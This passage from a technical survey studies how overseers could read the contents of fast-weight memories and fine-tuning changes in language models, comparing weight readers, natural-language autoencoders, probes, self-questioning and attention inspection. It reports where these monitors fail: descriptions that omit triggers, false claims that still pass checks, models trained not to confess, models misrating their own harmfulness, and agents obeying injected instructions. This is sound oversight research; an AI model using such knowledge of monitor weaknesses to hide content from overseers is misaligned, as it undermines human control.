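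Such a reader may be more useful for checking a suspicion than for describing a change from scratch. An overseer could supply a sentence, such as "I learned to send files to an outside address", and measure how much the weight change raises the probability the reader assigns to it. Chen and colleagues similarly used the reader's response to supplied sentences to choose which weights to remove from the original model. Removing 0.5% of the eligible rows of weights raised the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%.

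### Why the results differ so much

The scores look contradictory, but the studies asked for different things:

| Study | Content of each change | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | One topic | Average closeness to the topic, from 1 to 5 | 4.76 and 4.82 |
| Shenoy and colleagues | One hidden behaviour | Any of an agent's ten guesses | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | One behaviour | Any of 100 descriptions | 16% |
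| Chen and colleagues | One fact | Any of 100 descriptions | 2% |
| Swadha and colleagues | A document, mostly stored as text | Share of its key instructions | 39–44% |
| Swadha and colleagues | Habits learned from a document | Share of its key instructions | 1–2% |

The difference is partly due to how much the reader had to supply. Goel and colleagues' topic reader was always tested with the question and the kind of weight change it was trained on. It only had to supply a word or two, and a near miss such as "Artistic Expression" for "Art Exhibitions" still earned 4 points. To report a fact, a reader must get the subject, relation and details right, and a question without hints provides none of them.

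How the weight change stores its content seems to matter even more. Swadha and colleagues trained some adapters to recite a document word for word and others only to answer requests as if the document were in the prompt. At rank 64, their readers recovered about 92% of the instructions in 37 test documents from the reciting adapters. When the adapters had learned only the behaviour, the readers recovered 1–2% of the instructions in another 41 documents. Attaching these adapters still gave the model 47–58% of the benefit of having the document, so a weight change can have a large effect on behaviour even when a reader recovers almost nothing from it.

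The readers in this comparison had trained only on adapters that store text. A version trained on behaviour did better, at about 7%, but it had only 45 adapters to learn from and memorised them.

The studies also differ in how much the right weight change helps the reader. For adapters that store documents, it improved the reader's predictions by about 3.6 nats per token, nearly 30 times the improvement in Chen and colleagues' study. The models and texts differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the reader in that study had far less usable information.

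Swadha and colleagues also show why a reader needs a control. They gave an agent access to a base model and a fine-tuned version, and asked it to write instructions based on the differences. In a household game, these instructions raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%, but instructions from an agent that had studied an unrelated adapter raised it to 52%. The agent had mostly worked out what any competent player would do. When the fine-tuned models followed an arbitrary rule, such as checking the inventory before the winning move, agents with the right adapter stated the rule in 10 of 12 sessions, and agents without it never did. Tests of fast-weight readers should therefore use content that nobody could guess, and check that the reader fails when given the wrong memory.

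### Changes that nobody intended

Developers also want to detect changes that nobody planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each had changed on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories. A reader then had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

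They also gave the reader the original model's output and the weight change's contribution separately at each layer, instead of adding them as usual, so it can tell which part comes from fine-tuning.

On unfamiliar versions of Qwen3-14B, in familiar safety categories, this reader was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary reader and 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. When the categories were also unfamiliar, the figures were 56.3%, 47.0% and 48.4%, so separating the two inputs helped most in the harder test. On Gemma3-12B, however, this reader scored 51.9% in the harder test, barely above the 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, often did about as well as the readers. Yoshida and colleagues accept that readers, whose main benefit is a written account of what changed,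 show no clear advantage in classification alone. For a yes-or-no question about a memory, an overseer may well be better off with a probe.

### Turning internal numbers into text and back

All the readers above need correct descriptions for training, and none of them measures what a description leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems for activations, the vectors a model computes at each token. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. They train together to make ĥ as close to h as possible, so nobody has to supply the right description. The score is

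share explained = 1 - (average of ‖h - ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h - h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is what one would get by always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The two models start out by training on summaries of the text before each activation, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation is still missing from the text.

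This tests completeness directly, but it counts all variation equally, even though a small part of it can matter a lot. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) used activations from an AI agent that had read malicious instructions to predict whether it would obey them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple probe of the activations scored 0.85, while a classifier that used the verbaliser's text scored 0.57, so the text had lost most of the signal an overseer would need.

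A high score also doesn't show that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a round trip shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, which a wrong description can also do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with a test that replaced one claim in each description with a false one. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

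Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims usually hurts reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect is too noisy to use for checking a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, a sensible precaution because two models that train together could develop a private code. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour as training continued, but they also contained more unsupported details. These details increased more slowly when the verbaliser was trained to describe the range of activations that fit a text instead of a single one.

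Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than names and quotations, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more often right than claims appearing only once. If these patterns also hold for memories, an overseer could read a memory after several successive chunks and give more weight to general themes and to claims that persist.

### From fine-tuning to memory written in one pass

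A fast-weight memory would be harder to read for at least two reasons. Most fine-tuning changes in these studies encoded one topic, fact or behaviour, repeated over many examples, while a memory may mix thousands of tokens that each appeared once. The closest case is the model with 52 biased behaviours, and the reader identified fewer than a third of them. Fine-tuning also trains a model to produce certain outputs, whereas a memory stores whatever is useful to the later layers, in a form that may never appear as text.

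A memory could be easier to read in another respect, because the slow weights have learned to use it. The model can therefore already turn the memory's contents into words, at least for suitable questions. A reader adapter can also change the slow weights that compute queries, so it could learn queries that reach much more of the memory than the model's own words do.

Some existing methods fall between the two cases. *vSFT* (2026) describes a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) that turns a text into a LoRA adapter after a single pass through the base model. A hypernetwork also made the adapters from which Swadha and colleagues recovered documents at 39–44%, so a weight change can be readable without many training steps. But that hypernetwork had learned to store documents, which most test-time memories have not.

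Other models write into their ordinary layers. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier design, In-Place TTT, that adds rank-one writes to existing weight matrices. A rank-one LoRA adapter is also a rank-one change, so In-Place TTT would be a natural first design on which to test the methods of Goel and colleagues.

### How a memory reader could be trained

The design proposed below combines parts of these studies, but none of them tested it. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) comes closest, because it uses questions about earlier text to train models with fast-weight memories. But it trains the model to build a more useful memory and doesn't produce a separate reader.

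The main attraction is that the text the model has just read can serve as a free label. Nobody has to fine-tune thousands of models or write descriptions of them. The procedure would turn the planted-fact test for readouts into a source of training data:

1. Insert random facts, such as a made-up person's locker code, at random places in a long text. Let the model process the text with its slow weights fixed, then save the fast weights.
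2. Clear the attention cache and ask the model about each fact, once with the saved memory and once with the memory reset. Keep only the facts it gets right with the memory and wrong without it.
3. Load the saved memory into another copy of the model, with the reader adapter attached and no earlier text in its attention cache. Ask what the memory contains, without a hint.
4. Train the adapter with the loss above, where Δ_i is the difference between the saved memory and its starting values, and y_i is a list of the facts from step 2.
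5. In some examples, load an empty or random memory, and train the reader to answer that it finds nothing.

Without the empty cache in step 3, the reader could copy its answers from the text, and the loss would look excellent.

The filter in step 2 is meant to prevent false reports. The text used as a label covers what the model read, including facts the memory may have lost. If the reader were trained to state those facts, it could lower its loss only by guessing, so it would learn to guess. A drawback is that the filter also discards content that the model can't state on request but that may still affect its behaviour.

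A simpler label would be the last few dozen tokens before the memory was saved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of training on activations to prepare readers for answering questions. It took little compute and was often competitive with their own method, but with too much of it, some readers ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text. A memory reader might also learn to report only the latest tokens, which a gated memory preserves best, so the planted facts need to appear throughout the text.

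Another complication is that the reader's own question can change the memory. In the design of Cai and colleagues, reading leaves the memory unchanged and the model writes only at the end of a chunk, so a short question and answer would not change it. A delta-rule model writes at every token, so the operator should reload the saved memory before each question.

The empty-memory control also needs care because many memories start from learned values instead of zeros. *RoboDemo* (2026), a robot-control design, subtracts the starting memory's output for a query from the current memory's output, so an unwritten memory contributes zero. A reader could receive this difference separately from the rest of the layer's output, much as in the design of Yoshida and colleagues.

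To test completeness, a developer could borrow the round trip from natural language autoencoders without training a reconstructor, because the model already turns text into memory. The developer would reset a copy's memory, let it read the reader's description, clear the attention cache and compare the copy's behaviour with that of the model with the original memory. The description would then act through the weights, whereas in the completeness score it acts through the prompt. The comparison should be between answers rather than weights, because wording and order affect each write and the weights would differ even if the description were complete. A good result would still not prove that every claim in the description is true.

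Such a reader seems most likely to fail on conditional content. The key in a fast-weight memory determines when the stored value is retrieved, a role similar to that of the trigger in Goel and colleagues' experiment. If the comparison holds, the reader's description might include an instruction to delete files but omit the phrase that would activate it. The test set should therefore include conditional instructions, with descriptions of the condition scored separately.

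### What a memory reader would cost

Making the weight changes would take much less computation than in the studies of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' 17,184 facts and behaviours, at 64 training steps each, require about 1.1 million steps before training the reader. A test-time memory produces each weight change in one pass through a text.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10,000 texts of 8,000 tokens each, writing the memories takes about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The number of texts is close to the number of examples in Swadha and colleagues' training run. Training the adapter on 500 tokens of question and answer per text adds about 0.2 × 10^18 operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about an hour, though in practice loading and saving would extend this to several hours.

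Ten thousand texts may be far too few, since Chen and colleagues' reader did poorly with more examples than that. A million texts would still take only about 0.3% of the compute needed to train the same model on a trillion tokens. Designing varied texts and checking the results would probably cost more than the compute.

The adapter is small. In Swadha and colleagues' reader, it has 43.6 million parameters, or 87 megabytes at 16 bits each. The compute needed to run the reader depends on how often the overseer uses it. If a question and a description together take 500 tokens, reading the memory after every 4,096 tokens adds about 12% to the tokens processed, and reading it once at the end of a 100,000-token task adds 0.5%. Sampling 100 descriptions each time, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests, would be practical only for suspicious cases.

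Like a set of audit queries, a separate reader works on a saved copy of the memory, so it need not lower the base model's task scores. It can also run on another GPU, so the only delay to the base model is the time needed to copy the memory. However, the reader has no control over how the memory stores information. Training the base model to store information more legibly might help the reader, but it would change the model's slow weights and could therefore change its task scores.

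False reports can still do indirect harm, because an operator loses useful work by stopping an agent or wiping its memory over an instruction the reader invented. This would happen often at the error rates of Shenoy and colleagues' reader. Before acting on a report, the operator should search the original text, if anyone kept it, for the instruction, and test whether resetting the memory in a copy of the agent changes its behavior.

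## Asking the model what its memory holds

The simplest way to read a memory is to ask the model that wrote it. This requires no labelled examples and no adapter trained to report weight changes. But the overseer has to know roughly what to ask, and a fluent answer may not come from the memory.

### Putting questions to a copy

Asking a running delta-rule model "Has any text told you to delete files?" would write traces of the idea of deleting files into its memory. To avoid this, an overseer can pause the model, copy its fast weights and attention cache, question the copy, record the answer and delete the copy. The original continues unaffected, and the next question goes to a fresh copy.

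In Qwen3.5-4B, 20 copies of the recurrent state take about one gigabyte, and they can share one attention cache because none of them changes the cache's earlier entries. If the overseer asks 20 questions after every 4,096 tokens of input, and each question and its answer together take 50 tokens, the model processes about 24% more tokens.

A software fault can make the model answer without the memory it is being asked about, which makes the test meaningless. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) warns that most public code for hybrid models, which combine attention with a recurrent state, uses a restored state only if the next input is a single token. If the question arrives as a block, the code starts from an empty state and reports no error. On one model, the restored state and an all-zero state gave identical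 output scores, but the scores differed by up to 12.1 when the question was fed in token by token. An overseer should compare the restored and all-zero states this way before trusting any answer, because a copy of the model that still has its attention cache may answer well without its memory.

### Training a model to answer after a long delay

Next-token prediction rewards a memory for keeping a fact only if the fact helps predict a later word, so models get little practice at answering questions about old text. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Jinha Kim and Taksh Kothari add that practice by further training three public models on event logs from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The game's simulator tracks every object, so it can supply a question and the correct answer at any point in the log.

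Some questions are about facts that stayed the same, and others are about facts that changed. If a player leaves a key in the pantry and never moves it, the memory has to keep "pantry" until the question is asked. If the player later moves the key to the bedroom, a memory that still returns "pantry" is wrong. For a fact that changed, the delay before the question is measured from the last change. For two of the models, at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the game world must separate the fact from the question. The test requires changes as well as tokens because a long description can fill thousands of tokens without changing anything in the game.

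Each question goes to a branch that has seen only the log, and training discards the branch after scoring its answer. The combined loss is

L = α L_events + β L_answers

L_events is the ordinary next-token loss on the log. L_answers is the average of -log p over the tokens of the correct answer and its end marker, averaged over the questions. The gradient of L_answers passes back through the intervening events to the original write, so training can change how the slow weights store a fact as well as how they retrieve it. The coefficients α and β differ between models. For DeltaNet, the answer gradients were 12 to 16 times as large as the event gradients, so Kim and Kothari set α to 1 and β to about 0.016.

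The comparison models had trained on the same logs without questions. BABILong embeds short reasoning problems in long, irrelevant text, and the part of RULER used here tests retrieval of a single planted item. LaCT uses a small network as its memory and updates it one large chunk of tokens at a time, while DeltaNet updates its memory with the plain delta rule.

| Model | BABILong, events only | BABILong, with questions | RULER, events only | RULER, with questions |
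|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 25.60% | 31.08% | 87.39% | 88.85% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 21.16% | 22.48% | 80.24% | 83.52% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion (longer texts) | 22.60% | 27.20% | 68.83% | 75.83% |

On BABILong, LaCT gained 5.48 points and DeltaNet 1.32. The interval for DeltaNet runs from -0.16 to 2.84, so its true gain could be zero. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet's score rose only from 4.8% to 9.6%, so an overseer who asked it questions this hard would still get a wrong answer about 90% of the time.

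Task scores therefore improved as the memory became easier to access. Both benchmarks consist of questions about earlier text, the same kind of task used in training, which makes the improvement less surprising. Results on other tasks were mixed. DeltaNet's score rose from 4% to 16% on one set of questions about documents, but its score on retrieving several values at once, the closest of these tasks to listing a memory's contents, fell from 40% to 37% at 2,000 tokens and from 20% to 14.5% at 4,000.

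Kim and Kothari cannot say how much of the improvement is due to the delay. The extra training also teaches a model to answer briefly and stop, which raises benchmark scores regardless of what the memory holds, and their experiments with the timing of questions gave mixed results. The models trained on questions also used more compute, and each condition had only one training run.

### Answering a question and listing the contents

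A question like "Where is the key?" specifies a topic, but an overseer looking for unknown content doesn't know which topics to ask about. A model may therefore answer specific questions well and still be unable to list what its memory holds.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) measured this difference for behaviour a model had learned through fine-tuning. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never told it the rule. About 90% of the model's ingredient lists then avoided all five. When he asked which ingredients it would use in a dish, its answers predicted its actual recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. But when he asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five.

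Few dishes call for all five ingredients, so a perfect score of 5 was not possible. Still, the model had named 0.48 on average before the training, and adding 20 examples that listed the banned ingredients didn't help. Agarwal suggests that the model had learned to suppress the words themselves, which made it hard to name them even as things to avoid. The model might have the same trouble reporting an instruction in its memory never to mention a topic.

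Repeated questioning can produce a partial inventory. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes a method that prompts a model for all its knowledge about one starting topic, then does the same for each new name in the answers. According to the paper, the wording of the prompts affects the results, and the method gives only a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

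*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this method on narrower topics. For ancient Babylon, ten identical runs of GPT-4.1-mini each finished in about three hours and produced about 1,670 names on average. Any two runs shared only about a third of their combined names, so about half of each list was missing from the other. Llama 4 Scout never finished. After 96 hours it had produced 440,000 names, and most of its output was invented.

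To find out what the memory adds to the slow weights, an overseer would run the procedure twice, with and without the memory, and compare the lists. At the rates for Babylon, each list would contain over 800 names missing from the other even if the memory were empty. Some would be rewordings, but a few facts from the memory could easily go unnoticed among the rest. An instruction stored in the memory but unrelated to the starting topic might never come up.

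A model's failure to answer doesn't prove that its memory is empty. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models had stored facts from Wikipedia by showing them the original passage up to the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. A model might know where a band played its first concert, for instance, but fail to name the band when given the venue. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

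A small hint also helps. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. Random first tokens made the models less accurate.

Both studies tested facts stored in the slow weights. The direction of a question may matter even more for fast weights, because a query built from a stored value won't necessarily retrieve its key. An overseer should therefore ask about the same content in several wordings and in both directions, and let the copy reason before it answers.

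### What models report about behaviour they have learned

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe the behaviour, even though no training example described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with rank-1 LoRA adapters in a single layer. Models trained to take risky gambles described their behaviour correctly in 100% of answers. The figure was 85% for models trained to write insecure code, and 56% and 66% for models trained to play a game in which they steer a person into saying a secret word.

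The questions revealed a lot about the training. One was "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and another included a statement that the model's training concerned choices between two lotteries. Adding a single vector to the model's activations at every token also reproduced most of the self-reports. One plausible explanation is that the training shifts everything the model writes toward risk or insecurity, including its descriptions of itself. A fact stored at one address in a fast-weight memory doesn't have this general effect, so these results don't show that a model would report it.

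Self-reports can also become wrong when the model changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made GPT-4.1 models broadly harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct examples. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with their measured harmfulness. But in the trivia models, retraining lowered the average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Part of this gap may come from the harmfulness measure, which counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, an overseer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining worked much better than it did.

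In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) are more sceptical. They asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure, and compared the answers with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, almost no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Their answers seem to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave, biased somewhat in their own favour.

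Models also misjudge how a piece of text affects them. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a misleading sentence in a simple maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine out of ten attempts, but when asked, GPT-5.5 predicted that the sentence would not change its answer. Overseers can test directly whether something in a copy's memory is influencing it, by changing the memory or the input, so they shouldn't ask the copy.

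These studies apply more closely to slow weights than to memory. Predicting its own behavior is harder for a model than reporting what a text said. But the control in Blandfort and Pawar's study is easy to adapt to memory. If a copy of the model with an empty memory gives the same account of what its memory holds, the account is generic.

### When a probe finds more than the model states

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states were much more accurate than the model's written answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B classify 920 user requests by whether each one needed outside information, needed processing such as arithmetic, and would change something in the outside world. The classifiers got all three right for 94% of requests, while the written answers did so for only 68%. In three other models the gap was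 25 to 38 percentage points.

The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the model saw only four examples in its prompt. Classifiers trained on just the words of the same 1,600 requests scored 83–86%, so most of the 26-point gap could come from learning how the researchers drew the categories. On requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 60% and the word-based classifiers at most 39%, so the internal states did contain information that the word-based classifiers missed. The requests were in the prompt, so the study did not test memory.

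In Agarwal's recipe study, by contrast, the model's own answers predicted which ingredients it would leave out better than any probe of its internal states did. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, four points less than the model. The probe may also have detected the cuisine rather than the learned rule, since the model would leave soy sauce out of some dishes even without a rule against it. Neither method is reliably better, so an overseer with access to the weights should use both and investigate cases where they disagree.

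### Checking an answer

An overseer can apply the reset check for planted facts to any answer by asking the same question of a second copy of the model with its fast weights reset. Afendulev and colleagues ran this check in both directions on nine hybrid models, keeping either the attention cache or the recurrent state from an earlier text and clearing the other. Qwen3.5-4B found the right entry in a small dictionary 89% of the time with only its attention cache, and never with only its recurrent state. No model scored above 2% on exact retrieval from its recurrent state alone. So when a hybrid model like these correctly quotes earlier text, the quotation almost certainly comes from attention.

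The recurrent state still had a strong effect on behaviour. When told to answer only in a certain language, Qwen3.5-4B obeyed 70% of the time with only its recurrent state and 1% with only its attention cache. The larger Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the required language from its attention cache but kept answering in English. If an agent's recurrent state persisted from Monday to Friday and its attention cache did not, the agent might keep following Monday's instructions without being able to quote them.

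Some of the failures may occur because clearing half of a model's memory is an unnatural intervention. But the researchers saw the same split when they combined the cache from one text with the state from another. The result applies to hybrid models, in which attention can take over exact retrieval. Models without attention have to retrieve from their state, and the DeltaNet results on RULER show that they can.

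Yes-or-no questions make recall easier but lead to false alarms. Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had been in the list. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 98% of listed words, 87% of related but unlisted words, and 10% of unrelated words. If half the questions were about listed words and half about related but unlisted ones, a "yes" would be right only 53% of the time. An overseer who asks about an instruction to delete files should therefore also ask about similar instructions that the text did not contain.

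Planting a false fact tests whether the copy reports what it read or what it learned in training. Suppose a test document gives Perth as the capital of Australia, and the overseer later asks which city the document named. The answer "Perth" must have come from the document, while "Canberra" probably came from the slow weights. The overseer should do this in a separate run so that the working model doesn't act on the false fact.

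The planted content should resemble what the overseer is worried about. A model that readily reports a planted city might still deny having read a harmful instruction, as the AuditBench models trained not to confess would. A better test is to plant a harmless rule that includes a request for secrecy, such as "end every report with the word 'harbour' and never mention this rule". If the copy follows the rule but denies that the rule exists, the overseer should put little trust in its other denials.

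The overseer can check an answer by searching the saved input for its claims. This can expose false claims but not omissions, so the overseer should also pick suspicious passages from the input and ask about each one. Without the saved input, the overseer can still show that an answer depends on the memory, but can't tell whether the text said "sleep" or only related words such as "pillow" and "dream".

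## Attention beside fast weights: pairing weight memory with readable token memory

When the hybrid models tested by Afendulev and colleagues quoted earlier text correctly, they retrieved it from the attention cache, not the recurrent state. The cache is also much easier for an overseer to read because it keeps a separate entry for every token. Developers could therefore keep attention beside the fast weights so that at least part of the memory stays readable. How much this helps depends on how the two memories are connected and which one the model learns to rely on.

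### What attention lets an overseer read

A memory matrix of 128 × 128 numbers can keep only about 128 associations distinct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives this limit as the reason hybrid models typically keep attention, which can look up any earlier token exactly, in a quarter of their layers. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 both follow this pattern. Kimi K3 is a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026), with one full-attention layer for every three Kimi Delta Attention layers, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Other designs put attention in many layers but limit it to a sliding window of recent tokens, so older text can affect the output only through the fast weights.

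An overseer can check which tokens are available to attention. With full attention this is normally the whole input, and with a sliding window it may be only the last 512 tokens. For every new token, each attention head gives the available tokens weights that add up to 1, and the overseer can inspect these too. If a model is about to give the value of "mango" from a list, the overseer can see whether its heads are attending to the entry for mango or to a different one.

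For each new token, a model with ten attention layers of 16 heads each computes 160 attention weights per available token, or 16 million after a text of 100,000 tokens. Fast attention code never stores these weights, so the overseer has to recompute them from the queries and the cache. Recomputing them is practical for a few important tokens, such as the ones that start an agent's action.

Some models also filter the text before the main attention reads it. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes an "indexer" in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that selects which blocks of text the main attention reads. Tokens in the other blocks get no attention weight, so an overseer needs a record of the selected blocks as well as the attention weights. Operators who delete cache entries to save memory should likewise keep the corresponding text.

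### Why attention weights are only partial evidence

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results, so a token with a small weight and a large value can contribute more than one with a large weight. For example, two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 20 contribute 0.9 and 2. Position can also affect the weights. Behrouz and colleagues note that the first tokens of a text almost always get high weights, which can happen regardless of what those tokens are.

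As with write logs, another weakness of cache entries is that an entry's content may come from tokens other than the one that labels it. In a model with Qwen3.5's layout, text passes through three fast-weight layers before reaching the first attention layer, so even that layer's entries can carry content from much earlier passages.

The weights also don't explain why a head attended where it did. Zeng and colleagues, whose copying experiments on hybrid models came up earlier, traced this for a simple lookup by giving Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asking for the value of one key. They cut the model off after successive layers and found that the lookup first worked at layer 19, an attention layer.

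They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and stopped both just before the last token. They copied the recurrent states of the three Gated DeltaNet layers below layer 19 from the first run into the second, then let the second run process its own last token. In 99% of cases, this redirected the lookup to the entry the first prompt had asked about. Copying the states of two other groups of layers had no effect.

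The three layers mainly determine layer 19's query. When the researchers recomputed that query without those layers, attention favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts. It favoured the right entry in every prompt when they instead recomputed the keys without those layers.

After such a copy, the attention weights would correctly show which entry the model read, but the reason for reading it would be in the hidden state. If an agent's input contained two conflicting instructions, both fully visible in the cache, the hidden state might likewise determine which one the agent read. This extrapolates from very short prompts. In the experiment, the state had picked up its target from a question only a few tokens back, so the result doesn't show that content from a much older passage can steer attention this precisely.

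Another test shows that watching a single layer can mislead. Removing the output of the same three memory layers cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the entry. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the work is spread across more layers, and the researchers had to copy the outputs of five groups of memory layers together to redirect 98% of its answers.

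Removing a layer can also make its memory look more important than it is. Without the first group of memory layers, Qwen3.5-9B answered 1% of the questions correctly. But a fixed linear calculation on each token separately, with no memory, restored accuracy to 100%. To find out whether a memory matters, an overseer should therefore reset the memory and leave the layer in place.

Afendulev and colleagues swapped caches and states between texts and found that the two memories can have clearly separate roles. Each text contained its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. In all 600 trials with Qwen3.5-4B, the dictionary value came from the text that supplied the cache, and the language came from the text that supplied the state. The same happened in at least 98% of trials with Kimi Linear.

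The division is less sharp in some models. Falcon-H1-34B still answered in the required language 25% of the time with only its cache, compared with 41% with only its state.

### Three ways to connect a memory to attention

*Titans* sets out three arrangements, which differ in how far an overseer can separate the memory's contribution from that of the text.

In the first, the memory's output becomes part of the context. The model splits the text into segments and queries the memory with every token of the new segment S. It places the returned vectors h in front of the segment, together with a few trained vectors p that never change:

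input to attention = [p, h, S]

For each token, the overseer can add up a head's attention weights on h and compare the total with its weights on the text. This directly measures how much the head attends to the memory.

The vectors in h are memory outputs, not text, even though they sit among the tokens and attention treats them alike. If the segment contains the word "Friday", one of the vectors is what the memory returns for the query computed from "Friday". Its content may come from a shopping list in an earlier segment, or from hundreds of overlapping writes, so labelling it "Friday" would be wrong. It can be decoded into likely words, but this has the same weaknesses as decoding any other memory reading.

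The attention weights on h also understate the memory's influence. After computing its output y, attention passes it to the memory, which updates itself and is then read again:

output = y ⊗ M(y)

Here M is the updated memory, and ⊗ is a non-linear gate that combines the two. This second reading bypasses attention. Because y already contains old memory readings, a write log for this design would also record some old content as coming from the newest segment.

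In the second arrangement, the memory and sliding-window attention process the same input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs. An overseer can record both outputs before the gate combines them, or disable the memory branch in a copy of the model and see what changes. But the gate is non-linear, so the result doesn't divide neatly into shares such as 70% attention and 30% memory.

The third arrangement uses the memory as a layer that tokens pass through before reaching attention. Every entry that attention reads already mixes the token with memory content, so the attention weights are the least useful here for tracing where information came from. Behrouz and colleagues note that nearly all existing hybrids stack their layers this way.

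| Arrangement | What an overseer can measure | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in the context | Attention to memory vectors and to text | 26.67 | 97.95% |
| Memory through a gate | Each branch's output before mixing | 25.70 | 96.70% |
| Memory as a layer | Attention to tokens already mixed with memory | 25.91 | 96.91% |
| Memory without attention | No attention weights | 27.01 | 92.68% |

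The arrangement that exposes most about the memory's use also had the best long-context accuracy, though its perplexity was slightly worse than the other two arrangements with attention. The third arrangement was the fastest to train. The differences are small, and the models were small too, with at most 760 million parameters, but the results suggest a developer could choose an arrangement partly for its readability without losing much performance.

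### An independent test, and a memory for frozen models

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt *Titans* from its description, when Google had not released its code. They worked mainly on the version that places memory in the context. Their results support the memory but are less impressive overall. On a film recommendation task, adding memory raised the average ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, still slightly below the 0.45 of an ordinary attention model. On filling in missing words, the version with memory and an ordinary model both got only around 5% right.

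Di Nepi and colleagues blame the division into chunks, which were often only 32 tokens long. Larger chunks improved the results and would also let attention cover more text that an overseer can read, but they require more computation. With chunks of 256 tokens, attention also has to process 256 memory vectors, so each chunk takes as much work as ordinary attention over 512 tokens.

In a further test, they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory weights learn from new articles. After 50 passes, performance had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the frozen layers may have been unable to use what the memory had learned. The test measured general skill at filling in words, so the memory may still have held facts from the articles. Even so, the result is another sign that large changes in the weights need not change behaviour.

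*MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) had more success in attaching a memory to a frozen model, partly because it first trained small adapters to connect the two. Its memory module reads a document in segments of 512 tokens and updates a small network at each layer of the model. A question's tokens then query these networks, and the model's own matrices, with the adapters, turn the results into extra keys and values. The model attends to these alongside the question's own keys and values, but never to the document's tokens.

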